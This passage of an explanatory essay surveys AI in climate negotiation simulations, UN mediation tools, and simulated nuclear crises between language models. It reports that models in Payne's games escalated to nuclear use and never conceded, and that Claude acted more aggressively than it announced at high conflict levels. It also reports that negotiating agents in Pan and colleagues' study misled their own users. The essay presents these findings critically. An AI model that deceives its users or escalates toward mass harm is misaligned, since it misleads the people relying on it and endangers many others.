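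Members of a *climate club* promise a minimum emissions cut and punish countries that do less by charging tariffs on their goods. Under the rules in the competition entry *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), a club that cuts emissions at level 9 charges members of a level-7 club a tariff of at least 3. This basic version did better for the climate than the variant that best balanced climate and economic results.

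A later paper on the simulation, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2025), presents both the bilateral protocol and this "Basic Club". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the two led to materially different climates and economies from the same starting point, and that the club sustained itself in the configurations tested. This finding is more relevant to real treaties than the 2022 result. But in RICE-N a tariff also reduces what the importing country can consume, so club members harm themselves when they punish others, just as the Diplomacy programs did.

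The simulated regions are fictitious, although their designers fitted the model to real data. Their only objective is consumption, and they have no elections, coal lobbies or protest movements. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) recommend adding such social factors, along with groups inside and outside government that influence policy.

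They also want a better learning algorithm, because a poor one can make a good protocol look bad. A companion paper, also called *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, tested a protocol in which countries make binding promises that depend on what others promise. In theory, rational countries should quickly reach an efficient agreement. The early RICE-N results were "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive", and the paper gives the learning algorithm as a suspected cause.

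Researchers have since begun to drop the assumption that agreements are enforced. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), countries propose and evaluate agreements but do not have to follow them when they choose their climate policies.

### What diplomats and mediators have used

The best-documented uses of AI in peace work are much more modest than negotiating a treaty. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs says it launched an Innovation Cell in January 2020 to try out new technology for conflict prevention and mediation.

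One of the cell's main tools is the digital dialogue, an online consultation with up to 1,000 people at once. UNRCCA, the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for Central Asia, describes one platform, Remesh, as multilingual and anonymous. UNRCCA's *Youth from Central Asia and Afghanistan Engage in Digital Dialogue* (2025) reports that the cell held an AI-enabled dialogue with 40 young people in June 2025. In October 2025, a UN mission consulted 460 participants about a "structured dialogue", according to a list of articles from UN DPPA. Mediators in Yemen used a WhatsApp chatbot to reach more people, particularly women and young people, according to Digital Watch's *Peacebuilding and AI in focus at UNSSC webinar series*.

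These examples show that the tools work well enough to use, but participation figures don't show whether a consultation changed the terms of any agreement. The people who answer may also be unable to stop the fighting, and armed groups can ignore their replies.

Other tools help staff prepare. UNRCCA describes two. Diplomatic Pulse collects official government statements and makes them searchable. GeoGuard compares satellite and other environmental data with signs of conflict in 26 countries, but the comparison is not presented as proof that one causes the other. The Innovation Cell also trains political officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis, briefings and summaries, according to UN DPPA's *Digital Dialogues*.

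The organisations involved mostly describe AI as an assistant. A speaker quoted by UNSSC, the UN's staff college, said AI should handle repetitive tasks so staff can concentrate on judgment and diplomacy. A webinar held by the Finnish mediation organisation CMI (2026) likewise concluded that digital methods are a valuable addition to other ways of engaging people.

Even a background briefing can mislead a mediator. *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* cites a 2025 study by Steinert and Kazenwadel in which ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model by then, gave different casualty estimates for the same conflict depending on the language of the question. Two delegations that each asked in their own language could arrive at the talks with different casualty estimates from the same software.

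Negotiation simulators are more ambitious, and the case for them still rests largely on proposals. The RICE-N team hoped to turn its competition's findings into recommendations for policymakers. Payne suggests using language models to explore crises and test alliances, if researchers first check the models against known patterns of human behaviour.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne's own simulation shows why that check matters. In each game, the two sides were leaders of nuclear-armed powers, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out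 nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

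All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were simulated accidents, in which a rule occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, which was another kind of private information.

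The models also behaved differently when the scenario set a deadline.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents learned to exploit this. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated sharply, and opponents that had adapted to its restraint were unprepared. Claude's record of honesty was also misleading. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

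The refusal to concede may reflect the scoring as much as the models. Every game had a winner, even if it ran out of turns, so a losing player had little to gain from a concession. In Fearon's model, by contrast, both states gain from a settlement. These figures are therefore a poor basis for forecasting what AI advisers, let alone governments, would do in a real crisis.

The instructions also encouraged boldness by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, telling the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and could only make things worse. Payne acknowledges that the states and victory conditions were artificial, and that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the other features of the scenarios that had them. Each win record in the deadline comparison covers only four to eight games, so a few different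 results would change the comparison.

No people played the same game, so its results can't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. That study is better evidence of a difference between models and people, but it used older models.

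Chance may also limit what any simulation could predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute turns violent depends partly on chance. A simulation could therefore estimate the risk of war correctly and still fail to predict the outcome of a particular crisis.

The deadline result still suggests that a ministry that tests an AI adviser in calm, open-ended exercises may learn little about the advice it would give an hour before an ultimatum expires. Testing the same dispute with and without a deadline would take little effort. Researchers are also testing a wider range of situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

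### What a state could safely hand over

Preparing for talks is the easiest use of AI to justify, because diplomats can check the model's facts and discard bad ideas before they affect anyone. A model can search old statements, suggest trades across issues and play the other side in a rehearsal. Diplomats should treat the rehearsal only as practice in answering objections, because the simulated opponent may be more or less stubborn than the real one.

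The case for using AI to draft agreements between states is reasonable but indirect. Language models can write group statements that people endorse, and the single-text method used at Camp David depends on repeated redrafting, but neither fact comes from a trial of AI drafts in talks between states. Vague wording is especially dangerous in a treaty because two governments can sign the same sentence, read it differently and may have no court to settle what it means. Lawyers on both sides would need to check each clause for more than one plausible reading.

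AI has already been used in real consultations. Organisers still have to check that the summary preserves minority views, because language models represented these less well than other views when they condensed 1,000 opinions.

Mediating alone would be much harder for an AI system. The software would have to hold both sides' military secrets to filter information as the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model does. Neither state is likely to share its secrets with a system that the other state, or a company in an allied country, could inspect. A powerful human mediator can also offer aid or send monitors to make cheating less attractive. Software can propose these measures, but a government or an international body would have to provide them.

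None of this evidence supports giving an AI system authority to make binding commitments for a state. The Diplomacy programs had a clearly defined goal, while a government's own ministries may disagree about what they want. The negotiating agents that Pan and colleagues studied sometimes misled their own users, and a foreign minister who approved a treaty based on a false summary could not easily undo it. If an agent conceded a border town by mistake, its government would have to give up the town or break its word, and the other side might suspect that the supposed mistake was a trick.

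A negotiator with full authority would lose the advantage that Schelling saw in limited authority, because it could no longer say truthfully that parliament would reject a further concession. The delay before ratification also gives ministers, generals and legislators time to argue about the terms while the state can still refuse them.
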